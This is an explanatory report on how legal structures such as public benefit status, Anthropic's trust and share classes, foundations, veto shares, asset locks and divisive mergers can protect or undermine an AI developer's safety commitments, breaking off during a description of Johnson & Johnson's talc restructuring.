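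The lower bar also makes the status easier to adopt. The software company Veeva Systems went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

xAI went the other way. Elon Musk's company registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, and had given up the status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The change attracted little notice until CNBC reported it in August 2025, more than a year later. A reviewer should therefore check a company's status in the state's own register, and check it again before relying on it.

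Even while it lasts, PBC status mostly permits directors to protect the mission, rather than requiring them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's very high offer, even if they thought him the wrong owner. PBC directors, however, need not get the highest price when they sell the company, a Delaware court held in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors*, 2026). But they can usually still choose the highest bidder, provided they have weighed the other interests.

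### How a merger can get round a veto

Step 4 matters because Delaware treats each section of its corporation statute as independent of the others, a doctrine called *independent legal significance*. A company that follows the rules for a merger therefore needn't also satisfy the rules for amending its charter, even if the outcome is the same. In 1936 the state's Supreme Court held that a company couldn't amend its charter to cancel dividends it already owed to preferred shareholders. Four years later, in *Federal United v. Havender*, the court let a company cancel such dividends by merging with its own subsidiary.

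The doctrine can defeat a special share's veto. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a subsidiary of Chris-Craft owned preferred shares in Warner, which was merging with Time. Warner's charter said the company could not "amend, alter or repeal" its provisions in a way that hurt these shares unless two-thirds of their holders agreed. The merger would swap the shares for new ones in Time. The court held that the holders had no separate vote, because any harm to them came from the merger and their veto covered only amendments.

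*Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998) came out differently because the charter had a few extra words. Avatex wanted to merge into Xetava, a shell subsidiary. The merger would convert the preferred shares into ordinary Xetava shares and eliminate the Avatex charter, including all the preferred holders' special rights. But the charter gave those holders a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Delaware's Supreme Court held that they could vote, since those words would otherwise have had no purpose. It left *Warner* in place for charters without such words.

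Lab A's promise that "this sentence may be changed only with the consent of an independent trust" does not mention mergers. Lab A could set up a shell company whose charter omits the sentence, and merge into it. Nobody would have amended the sentence, so under *Warner* the trust would probably have no say. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise" would give the trust a much stronger claim to a vote. The 2025 terms for OpenAI's Class N shares include similar words.

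The doctrine has limits, because Delaware's courts can still block a lawful step that directors take for an inequitable purpose. A merger whose only purpose is to escape the trust would be open to challenge. But someone would have to bring that case and prove the purpose, so a clear veto is much easier to rely on.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic is a good company to try the whole procedure on because it combines PBC status, a trust and two kinds of special share. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Two months earlier, it had asked its existing shareholders to approve a new class of shares that would give its founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

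The company now has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
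| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

#### The founders' share

Class F is a single share, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders decide by majority how to vote it. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. If only three founders were left, two could do so.

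The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, Anthropic's board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms slow a hostile bidder, who can't replace the whole board in one election, but they don't substitute for the founders' votes. Once the share lapses, Class A shareholders would hold all of the general vote, and with it any override that depends on that vote.

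Class N stock would matter more at that point. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Neither can vote those shares on general matters, but the shares generally become Class A if an unrelated buyer purchases them. A large sale would create many new votes without Anthropic issuing any stock.

#### The trust's four seats

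The trust elects four of the seven directors, but its control over one of those four seats is conditional. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one "designated" seat and put it to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct.

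So the trust can freely fill only three seats, and the founders' votes fill another three. Suppose the trust loses confidence in the designated director, who sides with the founders on releasing a model. If the committee objects and the employees vote to keep the director, the founders' side has a 4–3 majority on a board that the trust nominally controls.

Daniela Amodei, a founder and the president of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". This exemption allows a founder to help decide whether to contest one of the trust's choices.

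The employees might well side with the trust, since many people join Anthropic because of its stated mission. But they also own stock and work for the executives whom a new director might restrain. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all the staff supported him.

The trust can also lose its board majority through vacancies. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats fell empty in May 2026 and was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could generally break a tie. The trust kept all its formal powers, but its directors couldn't win a board vote without support from those chosen by shareholders.

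### Who can end the trust

Class T has no expiry date, so the main question is whether anyone can abolish the trust or remove its powers against the trustees' wishes. Accounts differ, partly because they describe different documents at different times.

The trust's designers wanted an override from the start, with a supermajority of stockholders acting as a check on the trustees (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The required majority was to grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

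An earlier version of the charter contained a threshold that may have been this one. It started at 75% of all votes and later rose to 85%. The text that *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes gives two ways to meet the higher standard:

- 85% of all general votes, leaving out the trust's own shares
- 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A preferred stock (an early investment round) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock

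The charter didn't clearly connect this threshold to abolishing the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that, on a literal reading of the charter, Class T would last forever unless the trust agreed to convert it, though the author thought that reading "seems crazy".

loops read a later charter in early October 2026, before the public offering, and also found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary shares took the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. This is why step 2 tells the reviewer to read both documents. The charter can make Class T look permanent while the trust agreement lets other people dissolve its holder.

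Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the first public prospectus three weeks later and concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This is consistent with loops, who had expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering. The new charter added Class F stock for the founders and Class E stock for the employees. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says Class E holders vote on "specified protections".

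"Overrule" could mean abolishing the trust or only defeating its choice for the designated seat, which would still seriously limit the trust. The trust agreement and the amendment articles of the charter adopted at the offering determine how the trust itself can be changed. Mowshowitz's reading is the best starting point among the published accounts because it concerns the structure that took effect with the offering.

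#### Counting the votes

On that reading, an override needs approval from both the founders and the employees. If the founders' part requires only a simple majority of the general vote, Class F's 50.1% is enough, even if every public shareholder votes against. The employees' vote would then be the only outside check, and its strength would depend on the majority that Class E requires.

The count changes if the override takes a supermajority of the general vote, as the older threshold did:

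| Share of the general vote required | What the founders need beyond Class F | As a share of all Class A votes |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Nothing | None |
| Two-thirds | 16.6 points | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9 points | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9 points | 70% |

The founders' own Class A shares would give them some of the votes needed to reach these totals. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.7 billion together. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging by the 847 million in its charitable fund, which are about 5% of the company. About a third of all shares are non-voting Class N, so the founders would hold around 15% of Class A, worth about 7 percentage points of the general vote. To reach 85%, they would need about 65% of the remaining Class A votes.

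Without the founders, all the other shareholders together can't reach half the vote. This is a big change from the arrangement before the offering. Gioino (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter had studied that arrangement and found that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. If an override still requires a general vote, investors can no longer use it unless the founders agree, and the founders may be able to use it on their own.

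#### What a merger would do

A merger could be another route. Class T has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, which normally include mergers. Delaware law gives a class its own vote on a charter amendment that damages its special rights, but does not do so for mergers. So the trust can veto a merger in its own right only if Anthropic's charter contains wording like that in *Avatex*.

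A merger also needs the board's approval, so if the trust learns of a harmful deal in time, it can try to replace its directors before they approve it. The earlier charter required five days' notice to the trust before a transfer of half or more of the company's votes. That is very little time to find new directors, especially if one of them might face an employee vote.

Under Delaware's default rule, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to drop PBC status once the board had agreed, so the trust's influence over the board would be the main obstacle. Requiring a higher majority in the charter, or a Class E vote on the change, would add another. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of Class T, but this safeguard lasts only while those provisions remain in the charter.

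### Should anyone be able to override the trustees?

One argument for an override is that, without one, nobody could correct a small group of trustees if they drifted from their purpose or fell under the influence of a government, a donor or the company's own managers. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and Zinner notes that they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They have no financial stake in the company, which keeps them independent but also means that they lose no money if they damage it.

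Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand there, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

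Fried concludes that guardians need a limit on their power. If investors can remove them, he told Gioino, "I expect the guardians will back off" before a dispute leads to removal. He therefore prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, though he accepts that it is untested.

The same mechanism is the best argument against an override. The trust exists to restrain the people who run and own Anthropic, and an override lets some of them remove that restraint. They would be most tempted to use it when the trustees were doing their job, for example by holding back a profitable model they thought dangerous. They might never need to use it, because trustees who expect to be overridden will back off from good decisions as well as bad ones.

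The Ben & Jerry's case also gives only limited support for an override. Unilever had no easy way to dismiss the directors, so it transferred the disputed business instead. This shows the risk of protecting directors without an override, but it also shows that the protections failed to cover the brand rights. An ice cream company's owners lose money if trustees wrongly block a product, whereas people outside an AI company could bear most of the harm if its owners wrongly remove trustees who are blocking a dangerous system.

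Some override seems sensible, but the people the trust restrains shouldn't be able to supply all the votes. Anthropic's original design partly addressed this by raising the required majority over time. Class F makes the problem worse by giving the founders over half of the general vote, regardless of how much they own. Employees are a real second check, but they depend on the founders for their jobs. An override would be safer if it also required a majority of unaffiliated shareholders' votes, or a court's finding that the trustees had broken their duties. A waiting period and public notice would also give regulators and the public time to react. Shareholders could still remove a bad trustee if the trust agreement treated that separately from abolishing the trust.

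### What the trustees can decide about safety

How much an override matters depends on what the trust can do, and its direct powers over safety are small. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the company, and they hold the narrow consent right in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, adds that they can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, though this is weaker evidence than the filings.

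The trust also has rights to information. loops found that the pre-offering charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice could warn the trust that the company was avoiding its commitments through an affiliate, as Lab A did by licensing its model to Lab B, but notice alone wouldn't stop the transfer.

For almost everything else, the trustees have to work through directors. If they believe Anthropic is about to release a model without adequate safeguards, they can ask the directors they chose to oppose the release. If those directors disagree, the trustees can replace them, subject to the extra hurdle for the designated seat. The new directors then have to learn the facts, meet and win a vote. The whole process could take weeks, while a release can take a day. The new directors also owe their duties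 to the company as a whole, so they don't have to do what the trust wants.

The trustees have to recognise a dangerous decision before they can act, so their expertise matters. Neil Shah, the chair, works in global health. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That may be a little harsh, because Fontaine and Stubbs have both advised on national security, and trustees can hire experts or choose directors who know the subject. The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee.

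Changing the board helps only if the decision to release a model goes to the board. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit requirement for this. If management can approve a release by itself, the trust could hold all four of its seats securely and still learn of the release only afterwards.

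## Choosing an ownership lock: foundations, veto shares and asset locks

Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule its trust, and any lock that shareholders can vote away has the same weakness. *Protecting Corporate Values* (Ho and Harding, 2025) points out that shareholders generally owe nobody a duty of loyalty when they vote to amend a company's constitution, and that they can change even an entrenched clause if they all agree.

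*Steward ownership* is meant to fix this by changing who owns the company. Control stays with people or bodies tied to the mission, and nobody can sell it for private gain. Some versions also have an *asset lock*, a rule that bars the company from paying out its assets and surplus to owners or moving them to bodies that lack the same restriction.

Someone choosing between these structures should check each one for the same ways out: conversion into an ordinary company, sale, merger, payout of assets and change of purpose. An AI developer could also escape the lock by selling or licensing a model's weights, which would leave the company's ownership unchanged.

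### Danish industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a foundation that owns a business. Industrial foundations own Novo Nordisk, Mærsk, Lego, Danfoss and Grundfos, according to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025), an article on governing Danish foundations.

Denmark's Commercial Foundations Act (*Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, Retsinformation) requires the founder to give up the foundation's property irrevocably. The managers must be independent of the founder, and nobody outside the foundation can own its assets. A foundation therefore has no shareholders who could vote to drop its purpose or sell it to a bidder.

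The foundation's board can't change the charter by itself either:

1. The board proposes the change.
2. The Danish Business Authority, which supervises these foundations, decides whether to permit it.
3. If the change concerns the foundation's purpose or its distributions, the Business Authority must first get the consent of a second public body, the Department of Civil Affairs.

These rules apply even if the charter lets the board amend it alone, so founders can't avoid them by giving the board that right. Voluntary liquidation also needs the second body's consent, unless the charter set up the foundation for a limited period. In that case the board can decide alone, so a reviewer should check the charter for an end date.

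Suppose Lab A's founders give most of its votes to a Danish foundation. They would do best to put the promise about threshold X and safeguard Y in the foundation's purpose clause, because changing that clause takes the agreement of two public bodies, rather than the one needed for most other clauses. They should also write into the foundation's charter that it must keep a majority of Lab A's votes, because the rules on charter changes protect a ban on selling only if the charter contains one.

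The Act has separate rules for mergers, which makes it stronger than a Delaware charter that doesn't mention them. A foundation can dissolve through a merger only if the Business Authority approves and the surviving foundation has a related purpose. The merger must also serve the dissolving foundation's purpose much better, unless that purpose has become unsuitable or hard to achieve.

Payouts are hard to disguise. Anyone who receives a distribution that they knew or should have known was unlawful must repay it with interest. If the foundation can't recover the money, the directors who took part in the distribution may have to compensate the foundation. In a liquidation, the Business Authority appoints a liquidator from outside the management and approves where the remaining money goes.

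The Business Authority can still impose its own change to the lock, with the Department of Civil Affairs' consent, when a clause is impossible to carry out or clearly inappropriate. That would be useful if safeguard Y became obsolete. But Lab A's board could also argue to the authority that Y had become inappropriate because competitors were releasing models without it. The authority checks whether a foundation follows the law and its charter, so it would have no special expertise in judging that argument.

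Parliament can also change the Act. Deloitte's *Høringsudkast til ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde mv* (2025) describes a November 2025 draft that includes letting a foundation's executives make distributions. That change is far less drastic than deliberately abolishing the controls, but a founder who relies on a statute should expect it to change over the decades.

### Veto shares

Setting up a foundation is expensive, and running one takes staff. A *veto share*, also called a golden share, is a simpler alternative. An outside foundation holds the share, which lets it block a short list of decisions, typically a sale of the company or a change to the lock. The people who run the business make all other decisions.

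The Purpose Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes steward ownership, offers to act as the veto shareholder for companies that don't want to set up their own foundation. Ecosia, a search engine company, adopted this model in 2018. Its team had considered becoming a nonprofit, but according to a profile on stewards.gr, that would have restricted how the team used profits, and someone could in theory have converted the nonprofit back and sold it. A foundation would have been more secure, but it would have cost more and might have limited the business.

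American companies can build something similar. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) describes a Delaware public benefit corporation in which managers get all the votes, investors get all the economic rights, and an independent foundation gets the veto. The arrangement responds to managers' fear that investors will abandon the purpose and investors' fear that managers will neglect profits.

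The veto covers only what its terms list. If Lab A gives an outside foundation 1% of its votes and a veto over "any sale of the company", Lab A can still license its weights to Lab B, because a licence isn't a sale of the company. It could perhaps also merge into a shell, unless the veto covers mergers. Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's directors in a similar way, by transferring the disputed brand rights.

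A veto also only blocks changes. The foundation can stop Lab A from deleting its promise, but it can't make Lab A build safeguard Y or replace directors who ignore the promise. The share itself needs protection too, so a reviewer should check whether the foundation could sell it, whether Lab A could cancel it, and who would hold it if the foundation closed.

Purpose presents the model as the affordable option, but Purpose also provides the service. By contrast, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus et al., 2026), a motion by Green members of Germany's parliament, calls golden-share constructions costly, bureaucratic and somewhat legally uncertain. Both may be right, since a veto share can cost less than a foundation and still cost more than a legal form designed for the job. Legal fees hardly matter to a frontier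 developer, so the legal uncertainty is the more serious objection.

### UK community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company with a compulsory asset lock that its members can't remove. To qualify, it must satisfy a public regulator that a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community. The UK government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* warns founders that a company can stop being a CIC only by dissolving or becoming a charity.

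The FCA's *RFCCBS 3.7 Conversion from a community interest company*, part of the British financial regulator's handbook, describes a third route, in which a CIC becomes a community benefit society, provided that the society also has a statutory asset lock. According to Co-operatives UK, the conversion takes effect only with a decision from the CIC regulator. None of these routes lets a CIC become an ordinary company.

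The lock also limits what investors can take out:

- Dividends to private shareholders can't exceed 35% of profits in total.
- The company can't buy back shares for more than shareholders paid for them.
- If the company closes, shareholders get back only their original capital and any unpaid dividend.
- Interest linked to the company's performance is capped, so a lender can't collect the profits under another name.

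The last cap rose to 20% in October 2014, so the terms of this lock have also changed without any company having to break them.

For AI, the biggest gap is in the rules on transferring assets. A CIC can transfer an asset to another asset-locked body or use it to benefit the community, in some cases only with the regulator's consent. But it can also sell one to anyone at full market value. One passage in the guidance rules out any transfer of assets to an ordinary limited company, but the guidance's list of permitted transfers includes sales at full value.

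Suppose Lab A is a CIC and sells its weights to Lab B for a fair price of £5 billion. The £5 billion stays under the lock, but Lab B can release the model without safeguard Y. Lab A hasn't breached the asset lock, because the lock protects the value of its assets but doesn't restrict how a buyer uses them. Charity law had much the same limit in OpenAI's restructuring. A CIC can also use its assets as collateral, so a lender might end up with the weights if Lab A defaulted.

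The regulator also takes a "light touch" approach to enforcement and doesn't proactively supervise individual companies. It relies mostly on annual reports and complaints, although the CIC Regulator's *Complaints about community interest companies* gives a breach of the asset lock as an example of what might justify a formal investigation. This is probably enough for a small community café, but a frontier developer would have far more to gain from a disguised transfer, and the regulator would find the transferred assets much harder to value.

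### Patagonia's two owners

In September 2022 the Chouinard family, who owned the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, gave it to two new bodies. Chouinard (2022), in *Earth is now our only shareholder*, explains the split:

| | Patagonia Purpose Trust | Holdfast Collective |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A trust to protect the company's values | A nonprofit that funds environmental work |
| Share of the company | 2% | 98% |
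| Share of the votes | 100% | None |
| Main role | Approves directors and changes to the charter | Receives the profits that Patagonia doesn't reinvest |

The body that makes Patagonia's decisions has almost no claim on its profits, which go to Holdfast, a body with no say in those decisions. This removes much of the financial temptation to drop the mission, but it also means that Holdfast can't insist on being paid. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose* (2022) projected a dividend of about $100 million a year, depending on how the business did. By the time of Patagonia's 2025 impact report, Holdfast had received $180 million in total, according to FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report*, which is less than two years' worth at the projected rate. Patagonia may have earned less or had good reasons to reinvest more.

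The voting trust follows an Oregon model. Ho and Harding describe its three parts: a committee of at least three people that directs the trustee, a trustee who holds the votes, and at least one enforcer who oversees both. All of them owe duties to the trust's purpose, and none may benefit from what the trust pays out. The trustee can refuse an instruction that would seriously breach the trust's terms.

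Under an old English case, *Saunders v Vautier*, the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can agree to end it if they are all adults and are together entitled to all the property. Ho and Harding argue that careful drafting easily avoids this and can make a trust's purpose legally unchangeable. They regard this as the main advantage of a trust over a company.

The checks inside the trust are weaker than they look, though, because unless the trust's terms say otherwise, the committee can remove the trustee and the enforcer, who are both supposed to restrain it. Anyone copying the model should deny the committee this power, or at least require court approval for removals.

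The other weakness is that the trust isn't independent of the family. The Chouinards elect and oversee its leaders, sit on the company's board and guide Holdfast's giving. Fortune (2022) objected that the family had given away the profits and kept control. That is fair, but family control is less of a problem for Patagonia than similar control would be for an AI developer. The family set up the trust to protect its own values from later owners. Lab A's trust has to restrain the people who run Lab A now, which it couldn't do if they chose its leaders.

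### Germany's proposed company with locked assets

Steward-owned companies in the EU still have to adapt or combine legal forms designed for other purposes, as Triodos' *Characteristics of steward-ownership* notes. Germany's governing parties have agreed to create a dedicated legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (company with locked assets). The justice and finance ministries (BMJV and BMF) outlined it in their *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

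It would be the strictest asset lock covered here. The company would have to keep all its profits, and members who left would get back no more than they had put in. No charter amendment could remove the lock. The company couldn't convert into another German legal form. As far as EU law allows the restriction, it could convert into a legal form from another EU country only if that form had a comparable lock. If the company closed, any remaining money would go to another company of the same kind or to the state.

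To prevent avoidance, the ministries would also ban profit-linked loans, profit-linked investments and performance bonuses for managers, because each could pay out profits indirectly. They reason that nobody who makes decisions for the company should gain or lose personally from its profits. This reasoning is relevant to the concern that AI staff with valuable shares will want to release a model early. Cooperative auditing associations would check compliance every year or two, which is much more supervision than a British CIC gets.

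The outline also suggests that founders might be allowed to add clauses that nobody could ever change, for example on the company's line of business or whether it may be sold. Putting a safety threshold in such a clause would probably be a mistake, since a threshold that made sense in 2026 may be badly out of date by 2030, and nobody could correct it. It would be safer to make the consent requirement permanent and let the threshold change with consent.

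Nobody can use the form yet. Beck and colleagues were still asking the government for a bill in July 2026, and *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release from November, described the form as planned. The proposal also faces opposition from several groups. Germany's chambers of commerce argued in DIHK's *Rahmenkonzept des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2026) that it would help neither growth nor competitiveness. The German Bar Association raised concerns about financing, locking capital into uses where it does little good, and a permanent guarantee in Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

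The Greens support the form but want to allow profit-linked finance and bonuses. In their view, the lock works by separating votes from economic rights, so outsiders can safely share in the profits if they get no control. The ministries want to remove the profit motive as well. An AI developer that used the Greens' version to protect a safety commitment could raise money more easily, but its managers would have a personal reason to favour a profitable release.

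### Which exits each model closes

| Exit | Danish foundation | Veto share | UK CIC | Patagonia's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion into an ordinary company | The foundation has no such right under the amendment rules | Blocked if the terms cover it | Closed by law | Patagonia is already an ordinary for-profit company; the trust holds the votes |
| Sale of the company | Blocked if the charter requires the foundation to keep control | Blocked | Possible, but the asset lock stays | Needs the trust's votes |
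| Merger | The foundation's own merger needs public approval | Blocked if the terms cover it | The asset lock still applies | Needs the trust's votes |
| Payout of assets | Unlawful payouts are recoverable | Depends on the terms | Capped | Profits go to the nonprofit |
| Change of purpose | Two public bodies must agree | Blocked if the terms cover it | The company must still benefit the community | Needs the trust's approval |
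| Sale or licence of model weights | Depends on the charter | Depends on the terms | Allowed at full market value | Depends on the charter |

Koele's *Stewardship Ownership Foundation* uses a simpler classification, in which the veto share locks the mission, Patagonia's structure locks the assets, and the Danish foundation locks both. The Danish model is the best at closing the exits that company lawyers usually worry about. But none of the four models reliably closes the last exit in the table, because all of them were designed for businesses whose value is hard to separate from the company. Someone who buys a brewery's recipes, for example, still needs a brewery to use them. A model's weights are easier to separate from the developer, because anyone who copies them needs only enough computers to run them.

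In each model, someone with no personal claim on the profits has to agree before the owners can undo the lock. In Denmark and Britain, that agreement comes partly from a public body, and elsewhere it comes from a private foundation or trust. Anthropic's trust fits this pattern, but the OpenAI Foundation fits it less well because it owns part of the company whose safety decisions it reviews.

### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

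Supporters often point to the record of foundation-owned companies. Beck and colleagues cite *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 study by Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, for the claim that such companies can be successful, innovative and resilient in a crisis. That is easy to believe given Denmark's large foundation-owned companies.

Showing that the ownership caused the success is much harder. Founders choose which companies to give to a foundation, and they rarely go to the trouble for a failing one. Cost narrows the group further. Beck and colleagues note that the existing foundation models are often practical only for large companies. Comparing foundation-owned companies with all others therefore partly means comparing large, established companies with small, new ones.

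A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 80% of large companies and 10% of small ones survive for 40 years, whoever owns them. If nine in ten foundation-owned companies are large, 73% of them will survive. If only one in ten of the other companies is large, 17% of those will survive. Foundation ownership would appear to quadruple a company's chance of survival even though it had no effect.

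A fairer test would match each foundation-owned company with a company under other ownership that had the same age, size, industry and profitability at the time of the transfer, and follow both. It would have to include foundation-owned companies that later failed or were sold. Even then, founders who choose a foundation may be more patient or capable than those who don't, and this is hard to measure.

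Survival also doesn't show whether a company kept its safety commitments. A company can last for a century by quietly dropping every promise that gets in its way, and it may go bankrupt because it kept an expensive one. To test adherence, researchers would have to start from what the founders wrote down and check whether later managers followed it when doing so hurt the business. Good survival figures can ease the narrower worry that a company without ordinary owners will be badly run, but they are little evidence of whether a foundation would stop a dangerous release.

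### Can a frontier developer raise money this way?

The usual objection to these locks is that building frontier models takes tens of billions of dollars, and investors won't put that much into a company they can't control or sell. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it removed its profit caps.

The objection is strong against locks on profits. Suppose Lab A is a CIC and raises £10 billion from investors who want 10% a year. Paying them £1 billion in annual dividends under the 35% cap would require about £2.9 billion a year in profit. Even if the company becomes much more valuable, they can't sell their shares back to it for more than they paid. Few investors would risk funding an unprofitable AI lab on those terms, and the German form would offer them no share of the profits.

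The need to raise capital is a much weaker objection to locks on control. Foundations own several of Denmark's most successful listed companies, as the law firm Plesner's *Foundations* points out, so a company can sell shares to the public and still have a foundation as its owner. Share classes with different voting rights make this possible. Suppose Lab A is worth $300 billion and a foundation owns $60 billion of it in shares that carry ten votes each, while all other shares carry one. The foundation has 20% of the equity and 71% of the votes. If Lab A raises another $40 billion by selling one-vote shares, the foundation still has 68% of the votes. At the same share price, Lab A could raise $360 billion before the foundation's share of the votes fell to half.

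The Danish companies aren't a perfect comparison, because an established manufacturer can fund much of its growth from profits, while an AI developer may need money years before it makes a profit. AI developers themselves provide better evidence. Anthropic went public with its trust in place, and investors value OpenAI highly even though a nonprofit appoints its directors. Investors evidently accept limits on control when the expected profits are large enough, but they seem to resist limits on the profits themselves.

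Getting the shares to the foundation is the harder problem. Patagonia's family owned the whole company and could give it away quickly. The founders of a developer that has already raised several rounds of funding own only part of it, and existing investors would have to accept a new class of shares that outvotes theirs. A founder who wants a strong lock should therefore create it before the first large investment. After that, a company can still issue a veto share, which need not carry any economic stake and reduces investors' power over only a few decisions.

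### What ownership can't decide

None of these models defines safe conduct. A CIC has to benefit the community, but a reasonable person might think that a powerful free chatbot does so despite its risks. Lab A's foundation could comply fully with its ownership lock, holding every vote and never selling a share, and still approve the release of a model at threshold X without safeguard Y because it sincerely believed that the release would help humanity.

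An ownership lock is therefore useful to Lab A mainly for protecting a separate, specific promise. The foundation's purpose clause should refer to that promise, and its consent rights should cover licences and transfers of the weights as well as sales of the company. The foundation also needs people who can judge whether safeguard Y works. The Purpose Foundation oversees and secures the principles of steward ownership, and a guardian with only that expertise would have to rely on Lab A's account of the tests. Lab A would need to fund an independent technical staff and guarantee the money several years ahead, so that it couldn't cut the budget during a dispute.

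## Tracing assets through divisive mergers, spin-offs and subsidiaries

An ownership lock on Lab A achieves little if the model leaves Lab A, so a reviewer has to trace the assets as well as the votes. The procedure is to list what the commitment depends on in practice, then ask three things about each item: whether it could end up with a company that has promised nothing, what act would move it there, and who would have to agree. For Lab A, the answers might look like this:

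| What the promise depends on | How it could leave | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Sale, licence, copying or a division of the company | Lab A's managers, unless someone else holds a veto |
| Training code | The same | The same |
| Compute contracts | Assignment to another company, or a division | The cloud provider, if the contract restricts the move |
| Staff | Job offers from the other company | Each employee |
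| Cash set aside for safety | A dividend, a loan to the parent or a new budget | The board, and sometimes lenders |

Requiring consent to transfer an asset doesn't prevent the transfer if the only people who must consent are those who want it. Weights need extra care because Lab A could give Lab B a full copy and still have the original listed in its own records. A reviewer should therefore ask where every copy is and who can run it.

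There is no public evidence that any AI developer has divided itself, spun off a business or moved assets to a subsidiary to escape a safety commitment. This is only mildly reassuring, because a private group can move model weights between its own companies without announcing it. The evidence on how such restructurings work comes from companies that used them against injured customers, environmental regulators and lenders, and from a long dispute over an ice cream brand.

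### Johnson & Johnson's talc cases

Texas law allows a *divisive merger*, in which one company splits into several under a written plan that assigns each asset and debt to one of them. Some companies facing mass lawsuits have used this to put their valuable assets in one new company and their liabilities in another, which then files for bankruptcy. This manoeuvre is known as the Texas two-step (Bracewell, 2023).

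Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried this in October 2021, when it faced claims that its talc powder caused cancer. McDermott's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Bankruptcy Case for Lack of Good Faith* sets out the steps:

1. A J&J subsidiary, Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc., split under Texas law.
2. A new company called LTL Management received essentially all of its talc liabilities.
3. Another new company, with the same name as the old subsidiary, received the operating business.
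4. Two days later, LTL filed for bankruptcy.

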